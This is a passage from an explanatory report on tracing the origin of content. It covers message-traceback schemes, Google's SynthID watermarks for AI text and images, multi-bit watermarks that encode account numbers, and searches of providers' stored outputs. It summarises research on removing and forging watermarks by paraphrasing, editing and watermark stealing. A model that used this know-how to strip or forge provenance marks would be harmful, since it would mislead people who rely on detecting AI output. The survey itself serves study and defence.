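Path length is also an imperfect measure of how widely a message has spread. If Asha sends her warning to a group of a thousand people, it reaches them all in one hop, while the strike leaflet might pass from worker to worker through 20 hops and reach far fewer. Someone with enough fake accounts could perhaps forward a message from one to the next until the path was long enough to trace, much as false reporters can push a message over a threshold. Useful warnings travel along long paths too, so the rule protects private conversations better than it protects people who say something popular.

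### Finding the main spreaders

A few people who pass a rumour on to large audiences may matter more to its success than the person who started it. *Impact Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, proposed identifying these people while hiding those who played a small part. Suppose Bilal forwards the dairy warning to twenty members of his cricket club, and several of them forward it to large groups. The platform should be able to identify the members who did most to spread it, but not those who only received it.

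The scheme starts with a form of tree traceback, but a separate organisation, the tag server, holds the records that show whether a delivery took place. For each pair of people who have been in contact, the platform asks the tag server whether the message passed between them. The tag server always answers yes if it did, and answers yes with a fixed probability, such as 10%, if it did not.

The platform therefore gets a map of the message's spread that includes many people who never saw it, so anyone on it can plausibly say they are there by chance. Wang and colleagues prove that this gives less influential users differential privacy, a formal limit on how much the result can reveal about whether any one person took part.

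The platform then estimates which links are real. If a user has 100 contacts and the tag server gives false answers 10% of the time, about ten contacts will seem to have received the message even if the user never sent it. In an example with these figures, the platform sees only three apparent recipients and calculates a 90% chance that such a link is false. A user who seems to have sent the message to far more people than chance would explain probably did spread it. The calculation also uses the fact that each person on the map should have received the message from only one source.

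In simulations on data from real social networks, the results matched those from the true map for 82% to 99% of the most influential spreaders, depending on the amount of noise. More noise protects ordinary users better but makes the results less accurate. The scheme adds less than a quarter of a millisecond to the time it takes to deliver a message and needs six bytes of platform storage per message.

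Noise limits whom a trace exposes, but not which messages the platform can trace. A single report of the strike leaflet would still be enough to start a trace, and the most active organisers would be the easiest to find. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a reporting threshold to deal with false reports. Their privacy guarantee holds only if the platform and the tag server do not collude, since the tag server could give the platform the true answers. Repeated traces of the same message could reveal which answers were noise, so the tag server has to refuse repeated questions.

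### Prototypes without a service

No messaging service is known to have deployed any of these schemes. Bell and Eskandarian have published their code, and most of the other designs are prototypes that their inventors tested on their own machines. The test with Signal's servers did not involve real users.

Getting users to accept tracing is a bigger obstacle than speed, at least for the divided-authority design. A service would have to find a regulator and a moderator that its users trusted, possibly in every country where it operates, and persuade those users to accept tracing data on all their messages. In the ethics statement for their 2026 scheme, Wang and colleagues say that any tracing mechanism, even a narrowly targeted one, creates a privacy risk for all users. They argue that nobody should deploy their scheme without a clear legal framework and independent oversight.

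## The SynthID watermark, which marks a model's output

Unlike the schemes for tracing forwarded messages, watermarks on AI output are already in everyday use. The most widespread is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. Google has put it on more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio since 2023, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). If Asha made her picture of the filthy milking shed with Google's Gemini, Dev can find the mark without help from her, Bilal or Chitra. He will learn that an AI model made or edited the picture, but not who asked it to.

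### How a key leaves a mark in word choices

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the model's software then draws one at random from those probabilities. SynthID-Text, the text version of the watermark, changes only this draw. As *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) explains, the software combines the preceding text with a secret key to produce a seed. It uses the seed to assign each possible token a series of bits, each 0 or 1. The bits look random without the key, and the same token gets new bits when it follows different text.

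The software then holds a tournament. With two rounds, it works like this:

1. The software draws four words using the model's probabilities. The same word can come up more than once.
2. It pairs them off. In each pair, the word whose first bit is 1 beats a word whose first bit is 0, and a coin flip settles ties.
3. The two winners meet, and their second bits decide which word goes into the text.

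The usual setting is 30 rounds, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). That would require more than a billion entrants to choose each word, but software can calculate every word's chance of winning without drawing the entrants. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula. If a word has probability p before a round, its probability afterwards is p × (1 + g − r), where g is the word's bit and r is the total probability of all the words whose bit is 1.

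Suppose Asha asks Gemini to write her warning, and the text so far is "The milk tasted". With invented probabilities and bits, two rounds give these results:

| Word | Model's probability | First bit | After round 1 | Second bit | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sour | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.100 |
| strange | 0.30 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.675 |
| bad | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.150 |
| bitter | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.075 |

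In both rounds r is 0.5, so a bit of 1 multiplies a word's probability by 1.5 and a bit of 0 halves it. "Strange" becomes more probable than "sour", but with another key "sour" might have been more probable. A reader would find either word natural. Averaged over all possible keys, g and r are both one half and cancel out, so every word keeps the probability the model gave it. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) notes that matches between more than two words leave a stronger watermark but distort these probabilities.

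*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports a trial in which Google tested whether users would notice the watermark. Google compared feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by at most 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't annoy people, though a thumbs-up is a crude measure of quality.

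### Why short and predictable text is hard to mark

The detector needs the text and the key, but it doesn't have to run the model. It recalculates the bits of each word and counts the 1s. About half the bits should be 1s in text written without the key, but the share is higher in marked text because the watermark favors words with more 1s.

The more choice the model had, the further the expected share of ones rises above 50%. From the formula, the expected share in the first round is 3/4 − C/4, where C is the probability that two independent draws from the model would produce the same word. After "The milk tasted", C is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.30, so the expected share is 67.5%. If the next word is certain, C is 1 and the expected share is 50%, the same as in unmarked text. Later rounds add less evidence, because each round leaves fewer likely words to choose between.

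Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called", which a model will almost certainly continue with "Principia". If the model gives that word a probability of 98%, losing a round lowers it only to about 96%. The word almost always appears whatever its bit is, so the bit provides almost no evidence of who wrote the text. Facts, quotations and standard phrases are therefore hard to watermark.

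Length matters because a small excess of ones could easily arise by chance. Suppose the mark raises the share of ones to 60%, and the detector counts one bit for each word:

| Words in the text | Ones expected by chance | Ones in the marked text | Chance of an unmarked text scoring as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 1 in 4 |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| 800 | 400 | 480 | About 1 in 100 million |

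A real detector uses more bits per word, but the pattern is similar. A warning the length of Asha's would probably be too short to test, as would many rumours that spread on messaging apps.

The detector for the text watermark that OpenAI introduced in October 2026 caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). At that setting, a school that checked 1,000 essays written without AI would expect to wrongly accuse about ten students.

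Some detectors learn from examples how watermarked text usually scores, which can make them more sensitive. *TextSeal* (2026) found that SynthID-Text's learned detector performed much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and needed retraining for each new use.

### The image version

The mark on pictures does not depend on how the model works. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that Google DeepMind trained together. The encoder adds a faint pattern to a finished picture, and the decoder looks for it. During training, the researchers altered the marked pictures in many ways so that the decoder would learn to find the pattern after compression, cropping or colour changes. They also made the pattern depend on the picture, so that nobody could simply copy it from one image to another.

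Adding the mark as a separate step lets Google use the same system for all its image models. It also makes the mark easy to switch off. Google keeps secret the details of the networks it uses in its own products.

Gowal and colleagues published tests of SynthID-O, a version for partner companies. They applied 30 common edits to 10,000 photographs and set the decoder to raise false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures. It detected 99.98% of the marks when the strength of the edits varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The best of seven rival systems detected 83.37% in the severe test. These figures are Google's own, and Google has not published an accuracy rate for its public detector (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

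Plain pictures pose the same problem as predictable text. A logo in two flat colours leaves little room for an invisible pattern, and Gowal and colleagues say a system may do better to leave such images unmarked. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns users that very simple pictures and very small edits may have no detectable mark.

SynthID-Text is a zero-bit watermark, which means that the detector can establish only whether the mark is present, so it can't identify a user. The image version can also carry a message. SynthID-O has room for 136 bits, and 33 are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. Gowal and colleagues describe using the message to distinguish between models, between customer companies and, potentially, between users. The image version doesn't identify Asha either, but that depends on what the company chooses to write in the message,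 and some watermarks do carry an account number.

### Who uses the mark and who can check it

Google marks the output of its Gemini, Imagen, Veo and Lyria models with SynthID. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026 and puts it on images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, along with a signed record in the file. The chip company Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also use it, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says its detector will soon cover Apple.

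Google began marking Gemini's text later, in 2024, and at first only on its website and in its app. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, which looked for watermarks by querying models without the watermark keys, found no sign of SynthID-Text in the developer interface for Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a text watermark based on SynthID-Text. Anthropic was responding to European rules, but Every reports that the company applied the mark worldwide because it could not reliably limit it to Europe.

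Google had offered its detector website to selected journalists and researchers since May 2025. On 7 October 2026 it opened the site to everyone, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Access to the various detectors is now very uneven:

| Detector | What it covers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account |
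| Gemini app | Images, video and audio from Google | Signed-in users, about ten checks of each kind a day |
| OpenAI's verification page | Images, audio and PDFs from OpenAI | The public |
| OpenAI's text check | Text from OpenAI | Organisations that OpenAI approves |
| Claude's text detector | Text from Claude | Not open to the public |

Stellman (2026) writes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test for Claude's mark as of November. A student accused of using Claude therefore cannot run the test on their own.

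Google gives inconsistent accounts of what a negative result means. Its help page for Gemini says that if the app finds no mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture, but the Q&A on the detector website says that heavy editing can destroy the mark. The second account is right, since even Google's own tests missed some marked pictures. A picture that tests negative could also have come from an AI model that doesn't use SynthID.

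### What the mark and the check disclose

The mark discloses that Asha used an AI tool, or that somebody did before the picture reached her. That disclosure can itself be harmful. In *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, Southern (2026) points out that Claude's mark can appear on human writing that Claude has edited. If someone writes a complaint about the dairy in a second language and asks Claude to correct the grammar, others could dismiss the complaint as machine-made.

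Google's detector has the same limit with pictures, since a positive result shows only that AI "made or edited" the file. If Asha had taken a real photograph of the shed and used Gemini to brighten it, it would carry the watermark. The dairy could then use the detector's correct result to cast doubt on what the photograph showed.

A check can return slightly more than yes or no. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the guide to its checking service for developers, says a result may include the model and the time of generation when these are available. It tells developers not to infer an account or an individual creator from the result. An outsider would find that difficult anyway, but OpenAI could compare the time with its own records.

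Checking for the watermark also means disclosing the content to someone else. To test the shed picture, Dev has to sign in and upload it to Google. Rijo reports that the site deletes the upload after returning a result but keeps a "media signature", a kind of fingerprint, for 24 hours. Dev received the picture in an encrypted chat, so before the upload neither the messaging platform nor Google could see it. He is free to share what he received, as he is when he reports a message to the platform, but Google had no part in the conversation. With a text detector, the person checking has to send the text to whoever holds the key, which is a serious drawback if the text is a confidential report or a leaked memo.

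Gowal and colleagues expect that social networks and search engines will eventually do most checks automatically by scanning the content people share. An encrypted messaging service cannot do this on its servers because it cannot see the pictures users send. It would have to put a detector in the app, where users could study it, or have phones send pictures elsewhere to be checked.

Publishing the detector and its key would let Dev check the picture in private, but it would also help people who want to remove or forge the mark, since they could test every attempt. Companies therefore keep their detectors on their own servers and limit the number of checks, and Google also forbids bulk checking by software. Requiring an account makes these limits easier to enforce. People who check files therefore lose some privacy so that the mark can be protected. Gowal and colleagues mention that cryptographic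 signatures might one day let the public verify marks, but these would require larger messages inside the image.

### The argument that no watermark can be strong

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is still a good response to the original request. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough such changes could turn any good response into almost any other.

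If both hold, an attacker who keeps making changes and discarding the bad ones ends up with what is effectively a random good response. Most good responses cannot carry the mark, or the detector would constantly raise false alarms on unmarked content. So the final version is unlikely to carry it. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

The second assumption is easier to doubt. A legal clause or a proof may have only a few good versions, with no path of small changes between them. But such text is also hard to watermark, because the model has few words to choose between. The assumptions are most plausible for essays, stories and ordinary pictures, for which watermarks also work best.

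The proof does not establish how difficult or expensive it must be to remove the mark, which leaves room for Google's defense. Gowal and colleagues accept that "achieving perfect security is impossible" and aim to make important attacks difficult and expensive. That may be enough to keep the mark on pictures shared by people who have no reason to remove it, but it is much less reassuring against a well-funded disinformation campaign. The proof also covers only removal, so it does not show whether forging a mark must be possible.

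### Tests of removal and forging

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that an outsider could learn enough about a text watermark from a model's answers to imitate it. For less than $50, they could both forge and remove several leading watermarks, with an average success rate above 80%. They did not test SynthID-Text, but the watermarks they broke also use a key and the preceding words to favour some words over others. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) considers the same kind of attack, and SynthID-Text is among the schemes it covers.

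A mark can also spread to another model without anyone intending to forge it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that a model trained on marked text can learn to write marked text. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* tested this with SynthID-Text on a small downloadable model, Llama 3.2 1B. In 20,000 tokens of the trained model's output, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was about 1 in 10⁶³. Attempts to remove the mark raised that probability to between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 5, so some left almost no evidence of it. An inherited mark gives a provider useful evidence that somebody trained a model on its output, but for Dev it means that a detector could attribute a text to a company whose model never wrote it.

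Removing a text mark may take much less effort than forging one. Rijo reports that changing a quarter of the words cut detection of OpenAI's watermark from about 80% to 17%. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations" and explains that the company is starting by giving access to researchers. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, Anthropic expects Claude's mark to withstand copying and some editing, but warns that it may not work when a passage is short or mainly factual.

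Image marks survive ordinary edits far better, but deliberate attacks can make some of them much harder to detect. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked a range of academic image watermarks without access to their detectors. Against the watermarks that are hardest to remove, which change the structure of a picture, the attack reduced the best detection rate to 43%. The paper did not cover SynthID, so this figure may not apply to it. Gowal and colleagues say that they made SynthID withstand weaker, off-the-shelf tools that regenerate a picture to remove its mark, but they give no success rates for deliberate attacks. Their 99.72% figure covers only edits such as cropping and filters.

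When Gowal and colleagues published their paper, only trusted testers could use Google's detector. Opening it to the public has made the mark more useful to people like Dev, but it also lets attackers check whether they have succeeded. The daily limits slow attackers down but don't stop someone who needs to remove the mark from only one picture.

To defend against forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping fingerprints of the images a company generates. A picture would count as genuine output only if it had the right mark and matched a stored fingerprint. This would protect a real photograph of the shed from a forged mark, because Google would have no record of generating it. But the company would have to keep a database derived from all its users' pictures, very few of which anyone will ever question. Traceback has the same drawback. Gowal and colleagues suggest deleting fingerprints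 after a set period, partly because false matches increase as the database grows, but a forger could then exploit the missing older records.

### Models that people run themselves

All these marks depend on the provider's software. With SynthID-Text, the model produces the probabilities and separate code runs the tournament. With SynthID-Image, the encoder adds the pattern after the model has finished. When Asha uses a company's website, she has no control over either step. If she downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and runs it on her own computer, she also chooses the software around it, so she can replace the tournament with ordinary random draws or leave out the encoder. She could also use DeepMind's published SynthID-Text code to add a mark with her own key, but Google's detector would not find it.

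A developer could instead try to train the mark into the weights. Gu and colleagues found in experiments that this is possible for text, but that the model loses the mark when someone trains it further on ordinary text. Further training is one of the main reasons people download models, so the mark could disappear even if nobody meant to remove it. Gowal and colleagues list downloadable models among their unsolved problems, because an attacker who has the encoder or decoder can study it without limits.

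Messaging schemes avoid this problem by having the recipient's app reject any message without valid tracing data. The same rule would not work for pictures and text, because those made without AI are unmarked too. Unless cameras and human authors also mark their work, a missing watermark will not distinguish AI output from anything else. SynthID can therefore provide evidence that a participating company's AI was involved, but it cannot provide the accountability that source tracking gives a messaging platform.

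## Tracing an AI output to the account that produced it

Dev can use SynthID to tell that an AI model made the picture of the milking shed, but not to trace it to Asha. A company that runs an AI service can connect an output with a customer either by writing an account number into the watermark or by keeping its outputs and searching them later. Either method identifies the account that generated the content, which may not be the account that first sent it. If Bilal has an AI service rewrite Asha's warning before he passes it on, the new text will be traced to Bilal.

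### An account number spread over a text

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of a bot that uses ChatGPT to run romance scams. The victims won't check for watermarks, and if one messaging platform bans the bot, the scammer can move to another. Closing the scammer's account with the AI company would do more, but the company first has to identify the account.

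The obvious solution is to give every account its own watermark key. The company would then have to test a suspicious text against every key, and ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time. Cohen and colleagues instead build a number out of ordinary zero-bit watermarks. Four accounts need only a two-bit number, and the company needs two keys for each position in it:

| Account | Number | Keys that mark its text |
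|---|---|---|
| Asha | 00 | A0 and B0 |
| Bilal | 01 | A0 and B1 |
| Chitra | 10 | A1 and B0 |
| Dev | 11 | A1 and B1 |

Suppose Bilal asks for a text:

1. The software writes the text in blocks, each unpredictable enough to hold a zero-bit watermark.
2. For each block, it picks position A or B at random and uses the key for Bilal's bit at that position. Some blocks therefore carry the A0 mark and others the B1 mark.
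3. To trace the text later, the company tests it with all four keys. It finds A0 and B1, reads the number 01 and looks up Bilal.

The number of keys grows slowly with the number of accounts, and 28 positions and 56 keys are enough for 180 million accounts. But the text needs at least one block for every position, and because the software picks positions at random, some come up several times before others come up at all. By the formula that Cohen and colleagues use, a text needs about 287 blocks for a 99.9% chance of covering all 28 positions. Even if a block took only 20 words, the text would need more than 5,700 words. A single block is enough to show that the text has a watermark, so the company could often tell that its model wrote a short passage without being able to tell which account produced it.

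### Users who ask many times or work together

Earlier proofs about watermarks covered a single text generated from a single prompt. Real users write new prompts based on earlier replies, and may combine several replies into one document. Cohen and colleagues call this adaptive prompting and show that the earlier guarantees don't extend to it.

Their counterexample is an artificial watermark that turns off whenever the prompt contains marked text. It passes the single-prompt test because a first answer always has the mark, but a user who pastes that answer into a second prompt gets unmarked text. Security for one prompt therefore does not imply security for two. Cohen and colleagues had believed that it did for certain schemes, until Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn found the error in an earlier version of the paper. Cohen's group then proved directly that one existing zero-bit scheme, by Christ,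 Gunn and Or Zamir, withstands adaptive prompting.

Users can also combine their outputs. Suppose Bilal and Chitra each generate part of a leaflet and join the parts. The company finds all four marks. In the basic construction, the software records a 0 whenever it finds the key for 0, so it reads the number 00 and identifies Asha as the source, though she had nothing to do with the leaflet.

To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues replace short account numbers with fingerprinting codes, which film distributors can use to trace leaked copies. Each account gets a long string of bits. If the strings were 1,000 random bits long, Bilal's and Chitra's would agree in about 500 places, and any mixture of the two would have to match both there. In each of the other places, the mixture would match one of the two, so at least one of their strings would match it in about 750 places or more. Dev's string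 would match it in only about 500 places, by chance. With three people colluding, a clever enough mixture could defeat this simple count, so real fingerprinting codes choose their bits more carefully. Their length grows roughly with the square of the number of people who might collude.

The main theorem is that a trace will identify at least one of the colluding users and no innocent ones, except with negligible probability. It cannot promise to find all of them, because they could simply publish text from one account. The theorem depends on several conditions:

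- The number of colluders stays below a limit set in advance.
- Enough blocks survive in the final text, though they can come from different answers and appear in any order.
- The underlying zero-bit watermark almost never appears in unrelated text, and it withstands adaptive prompting.
- The watermark is undetectable, meaning that no feasible test without the key can distinguish marked text from unmarked text.

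Most text watermarks fail the last condition, undetectability. If colluding users could tell the marks apart, they might keep only blocks that encode the same position, and the company could then recover only a single bit. Without undetectability, Cohen and colleagues can guarantee a trace only if the final text contains nearly everything the model wrote for the colluders. The scheme they proved adaptively secure also recognises a block only if it survives word for word.

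Their paper contains proofs but no measurements. The fingerprinting code in the theorem has what they call "very large constants", so the texts might have to be extremely long. Tracing also takes longer as the service adds accounts, because the software compares the recovered string with each account's string. The company could save time by checking only suspected accounts.

The theorem protects innocent users from other users but not from the company, which has the keys and could produce a text with anybody's number in it, just as a messaging platform can forge a franking tag. The company can also test any text at any time, without first receiving any reports.

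### What tests on real models found

*Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme for much shorter texts. The scheme divides the account number into segments and assigns each token of the text to one of them. Earlier schemes assigned tokens unevenly, which left very little evidence for some segments. This one balances the assignment and adds an error-correcting code, whose extra information lets the software repair a few misread segments.

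Qu and colleagues embedded a 20-bit number, enough for about a million accounts, in 200-token texts and recovered the whole number from 97.6% of them. The best earlier method, by Yoo and colleagues, recovered it from 49.2%. When an attacker copied marked text into other writing, the rates were 90% and 32% respectively. Qu and colleagues also proved that their mark survives an average of 17 insertions, deletions or substitutions per 200-token text. Their method read a 32-bit number in 0.6 seconds, while an earlier method that tried every possible number took 8,300 seconds.

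They criticise the scheme by Cohen and colleagues because deleting a sentence could destroy a block and the bit it carried. The objection is fair for short texts. In longer ones, the same bit appears in several blocks, and the theorem allows for lost blocks as long as enough remain.

Later schemes carry longer numbers. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) spreads each bit over many tokens and gives more weight to clearer evidence when reading the number. It recovered whole 32-bit numbers, enough for 4.3 billion accounts, from 89.8% of 200-token texts, compared with 20.8% for an earlier scheme called BiMark. With 16-bit numbers, WeaveMark recovered 96.6% from unedited text, 86.0% after synonyms replaced a tenth of the tokens, and 44.2% after they replaced a fifth.

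In the same tests, the scheme by Qu and colleagues recovered 83.5% of 16-bit numbers, and only at a setting that noticeably worsened the model's summaries and translations. Qu and colleagues reported a much higher rate for a longer number, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the model and the settings.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, were much more pessimistic. They compared their scheme with eight earlier ones. Their tests of edited text used 32-bit numbers and settings that barely affected writing quality. After 10% of the words were edited, every scheme almost always failed to recover the full number. The best scheme read about 71% of the bits correctly, where guessing would get 50%. After another AI model had paraphrased the text, every scheme did little better than guessing.

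WeaveMark came out later and was not part of this comparison. Gloaguen and colleagues also had their model choose words less randomly than Park and colleagues did, which leaves less room for a mark. Customers use models in different ways, so a company could not count on the better results.

Some published accuracy rates count individual bits, which makes a scheme look more useful than it is. A company needs the whole number, because one wrong bit may lead to a different customer. In tests by Park and colleagues, BiMark read 93.2% of bits correctly but recovered the whole number only 20.8% of the time. *HiMark* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.01% accuracy for 32 bits in 300 tokens after paraphrasing. This appears to be a rate per bit, since some rival schemes in the same tests scored about 50%, which is what guessing each bit would give. If each bit had an independent 90% chance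 of being right, all 32 would be right only about 3% of the time.

### Account numbers in text nobody marked

Most of these tests used text that the researchers knew was marked, but a company that receives a suspicious leaflet doesn't know whether it is marked. If a person wrote the leaflet without AI, the software should find no number, but many schemes will produce one anyway.

*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) explains why false matches become more likely as accounts are added. Some schemes score a text against every account and report the best match. Suppose an unmarked text has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given account. With a million accounts, the chance that it matches at least one is about 63%. The company can require a stronger match, but it will then miss more of the text its model wrote.

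Error correction can add to the problem because it turns a damaged number into the nearest valid one, and it may find a valid number even when the input is only noise. In *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reproduced the scheme by Qu and colleagues and found that it classed more than 90% of unmarked texts as marked. They were promoting a rival design, but the result is consistent with how error correction works. The 97.6% recovery rate was measured on marked text, so it doesn't show how often unmarked text is classed as marked.

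Such a mistake is more likely to harm someone if the company has assigned a large share of the possible numbers. With a million accounts in a 20-bit system, a random number would almost always point to a real customer. With 180 million accounts in a 32-bit system, it would do so about once in 24 tries.

The researchers propose several remedies, all with drawbacks. Gloaguen and colleagues describe using some of the bits as a check on the rest, which leaves fewer for the account number. Fu and Russell use some tokens to show that a watermark is present and others to identify the account. Park and colleagues tried a similar division, and their recovery rate for 32-bit numbers fell from 89.8% to 71.2%. Kim and colleagues repeat a short message in separate blocks and accept it only if enough blocks agree. When a tenth of the words were replaced by synonyms, their scheme detected 96.5% of marked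 texts and raised false alarms on 2% of unmarked ones. That false-alarm rate is far below 90%, but a company that checked 10,000 human-written texts would still wrongly flag about 200.

### Searching the provider's stored outputs

A company that keeps its customers' conversations can search them for a suspicious text without needing a watermark. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues proposed this method for detecting paraphrased AI-generated text. Their software searched 15 million stored outputs for ones with a similar meaning. It detected between 80% and 97% of paraphrased passages and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones. India's proposed database of message hashes would work similarly, but an AI company has the readable text, so it can also find altered copies.

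One criminal case shows how investigators can use such records. US agents had spent a year trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web, according to Brewster (2025) in Forbes. The administrator then told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses, according to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). The government obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to disclose information about whoever had entered the prompts, including names, addresses, payment details and other conversations. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet. The warrant was the first known US federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though others may have been under seal.

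The agents had the text and wanted the account, as the Indian police do when they order WhatsApp to identify a first originator. But they had obtained the text from the suspect, and it included long, distinctive responses, so Pfefferkorn considered a false match very unlikely and the warrant properly limited. A search for a short or common prompt could identify many innocent people. Pfefferkorn compares this with the "reverse warrants" that US police have used to obtain the names of everyone who searched Google for a certain phrase or was near a certain place. Google eventually stopped storing Android users' location histories on its own systems, so it could no longer hand them over.

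Pfefferkorn also asks what OpenAI can search for when a warrant doesn't name an account, how far back it can look, and whether it would resist a warrant based on prompts about a protest. OpenAI's policy at the time required requests to identify the account "unambiguously", but it was unclear how the company would apply this to a prompt that several people had used. OpenAI's December 2025 policy for US authorities requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before the company discloses user data, except in emergencies (OpenAI, 2025).

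OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. That was very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but Pfefferkorn expected the number to rise as more investigators learned what the company could provide. Pfefferkorn (2026) adds that as a model remembers more about its user, it becomes more useful and the company's log of the user's life becomes more complete.

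The company does not fully control how long it keeps the records. During a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to retain consumer conversations indefinitely. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but the newspaper still wanted the company to keep certain data from April to September. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) reported that in November the newspaper was also demanding 20 million private conversations. A store of outputs kept for tracing would be open to the same kind of demand, although neither of these was an attempt to trace the author of a particular text.

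If a watermark contains an account number, the company does not need to keep the text, only its keys and a list of which number belongs to whom. It can then trace an output years after deleting the conversation, which may surprise a customer who believes that deletion removed the connection. However, a long exact match with stored text is much stronger evidence than a number recovered from a few hundred tokens. A company that has both could check the number against its stored records before acting on it.

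### AI services that promise not to see the request

Pfefferkorn's rule for user data, "if you keep it, they will come", applies to data that a company can read. Some AI services promise that they cannot read their users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Meta's Private Processing provides AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Both run the model inside trusted hardware.

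Apple in 2024 and Meta in 2025 made similar promises about their systems. The user's device encrypts the request so that only the protected part of the server can read it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. An anonymous credential shows that the request comes from a legitimate user without showing which one. The server does not keep the request or the answer once it has finished, and only restricted technical logs can leave the protected hardware.

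If these systems work as described, neither company has a collection of outputs to search. The model's software receives no account name, so it can't write an account number into a watermark. A zero-bit watermark, which is the same for every user, would be compatible with the promise, and Google says its SynthID detector will soon cover Apple. But the two descriptions explain how the servers protect requests and don't include any system for marking the answers.

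The two descriptions also do not cover what would happen if a court ordered Apple or Meta to identify the user behind a harmful output, or how either company would recognise one person who repeatedly misused the service. The companies could truthfully answer that they have no record. Investigators would then have to look for the output on the user's device or ask the people who received it, much as they do with an encrypted message. Neither description establishes whether a company could trace outputs to accounts and still keep its promise.

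### Stopping a scammer or exposing an author

The case for identifying accounts is strongest against repeated abuse. A company that finds a scammer's account can close it, and the scammer then has to obtain another one. Fu and Russell point out that a watermark could also reduce surveillance, because the company could find spammers from the spam itself instead of monitoring every customer's requests. Their condition is that the company tells its customers about the watermark.

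The same mark could expose people who have good reason to hide. Suppose Asha does work at the dairy and worries that her manager will recognise her style. She asks an AI service to rewrite her warning, and the new version carries her account number. Fu and Russell describe this danger for anyone who uses a model to disguise their writing. The dairy couldn't read the number without the company's key, but it might persuade a court to order a trace. For such cases, *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025), which describes another scheme of this kind, advises companies to anonymise or encrypt the numbers and warns against relying on a watermark as the only evidence when the stakes are high. Encryption would protect Asha if somebody stole the detector, but the company could still identify her.

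False attribution is also less of a danger with a scammer. A bot sends thousands of messages, so the company can wait until many of them lead to the same account. Two unmarked texts would rarely produce the same 32-bit number by chance. A single leaflet can't be confirmed this way, and an innocent person could lose their job or freedom because of a mistake. Account numbers are therefore most useful against high-volume abuse, where closing an account may be enough, and least useful as evidence that a particular person wrote a particular short text.

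Anonymous authors still have some protection because short texts are hard to mark, but that protection is shrinking. WeaveMark recovered 16-bit numbers from 76% of texts only 50 tokens long, about the length of Asha's warning. Sixteen bits can distinguish only 65,536 accounts, which is too few for a service like ChatGPT but more than enough for a company that gives its employees an AI assistant and wants to know which of them used it to write a leaflet.

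## Content Credentials, the signed record of a file's origin

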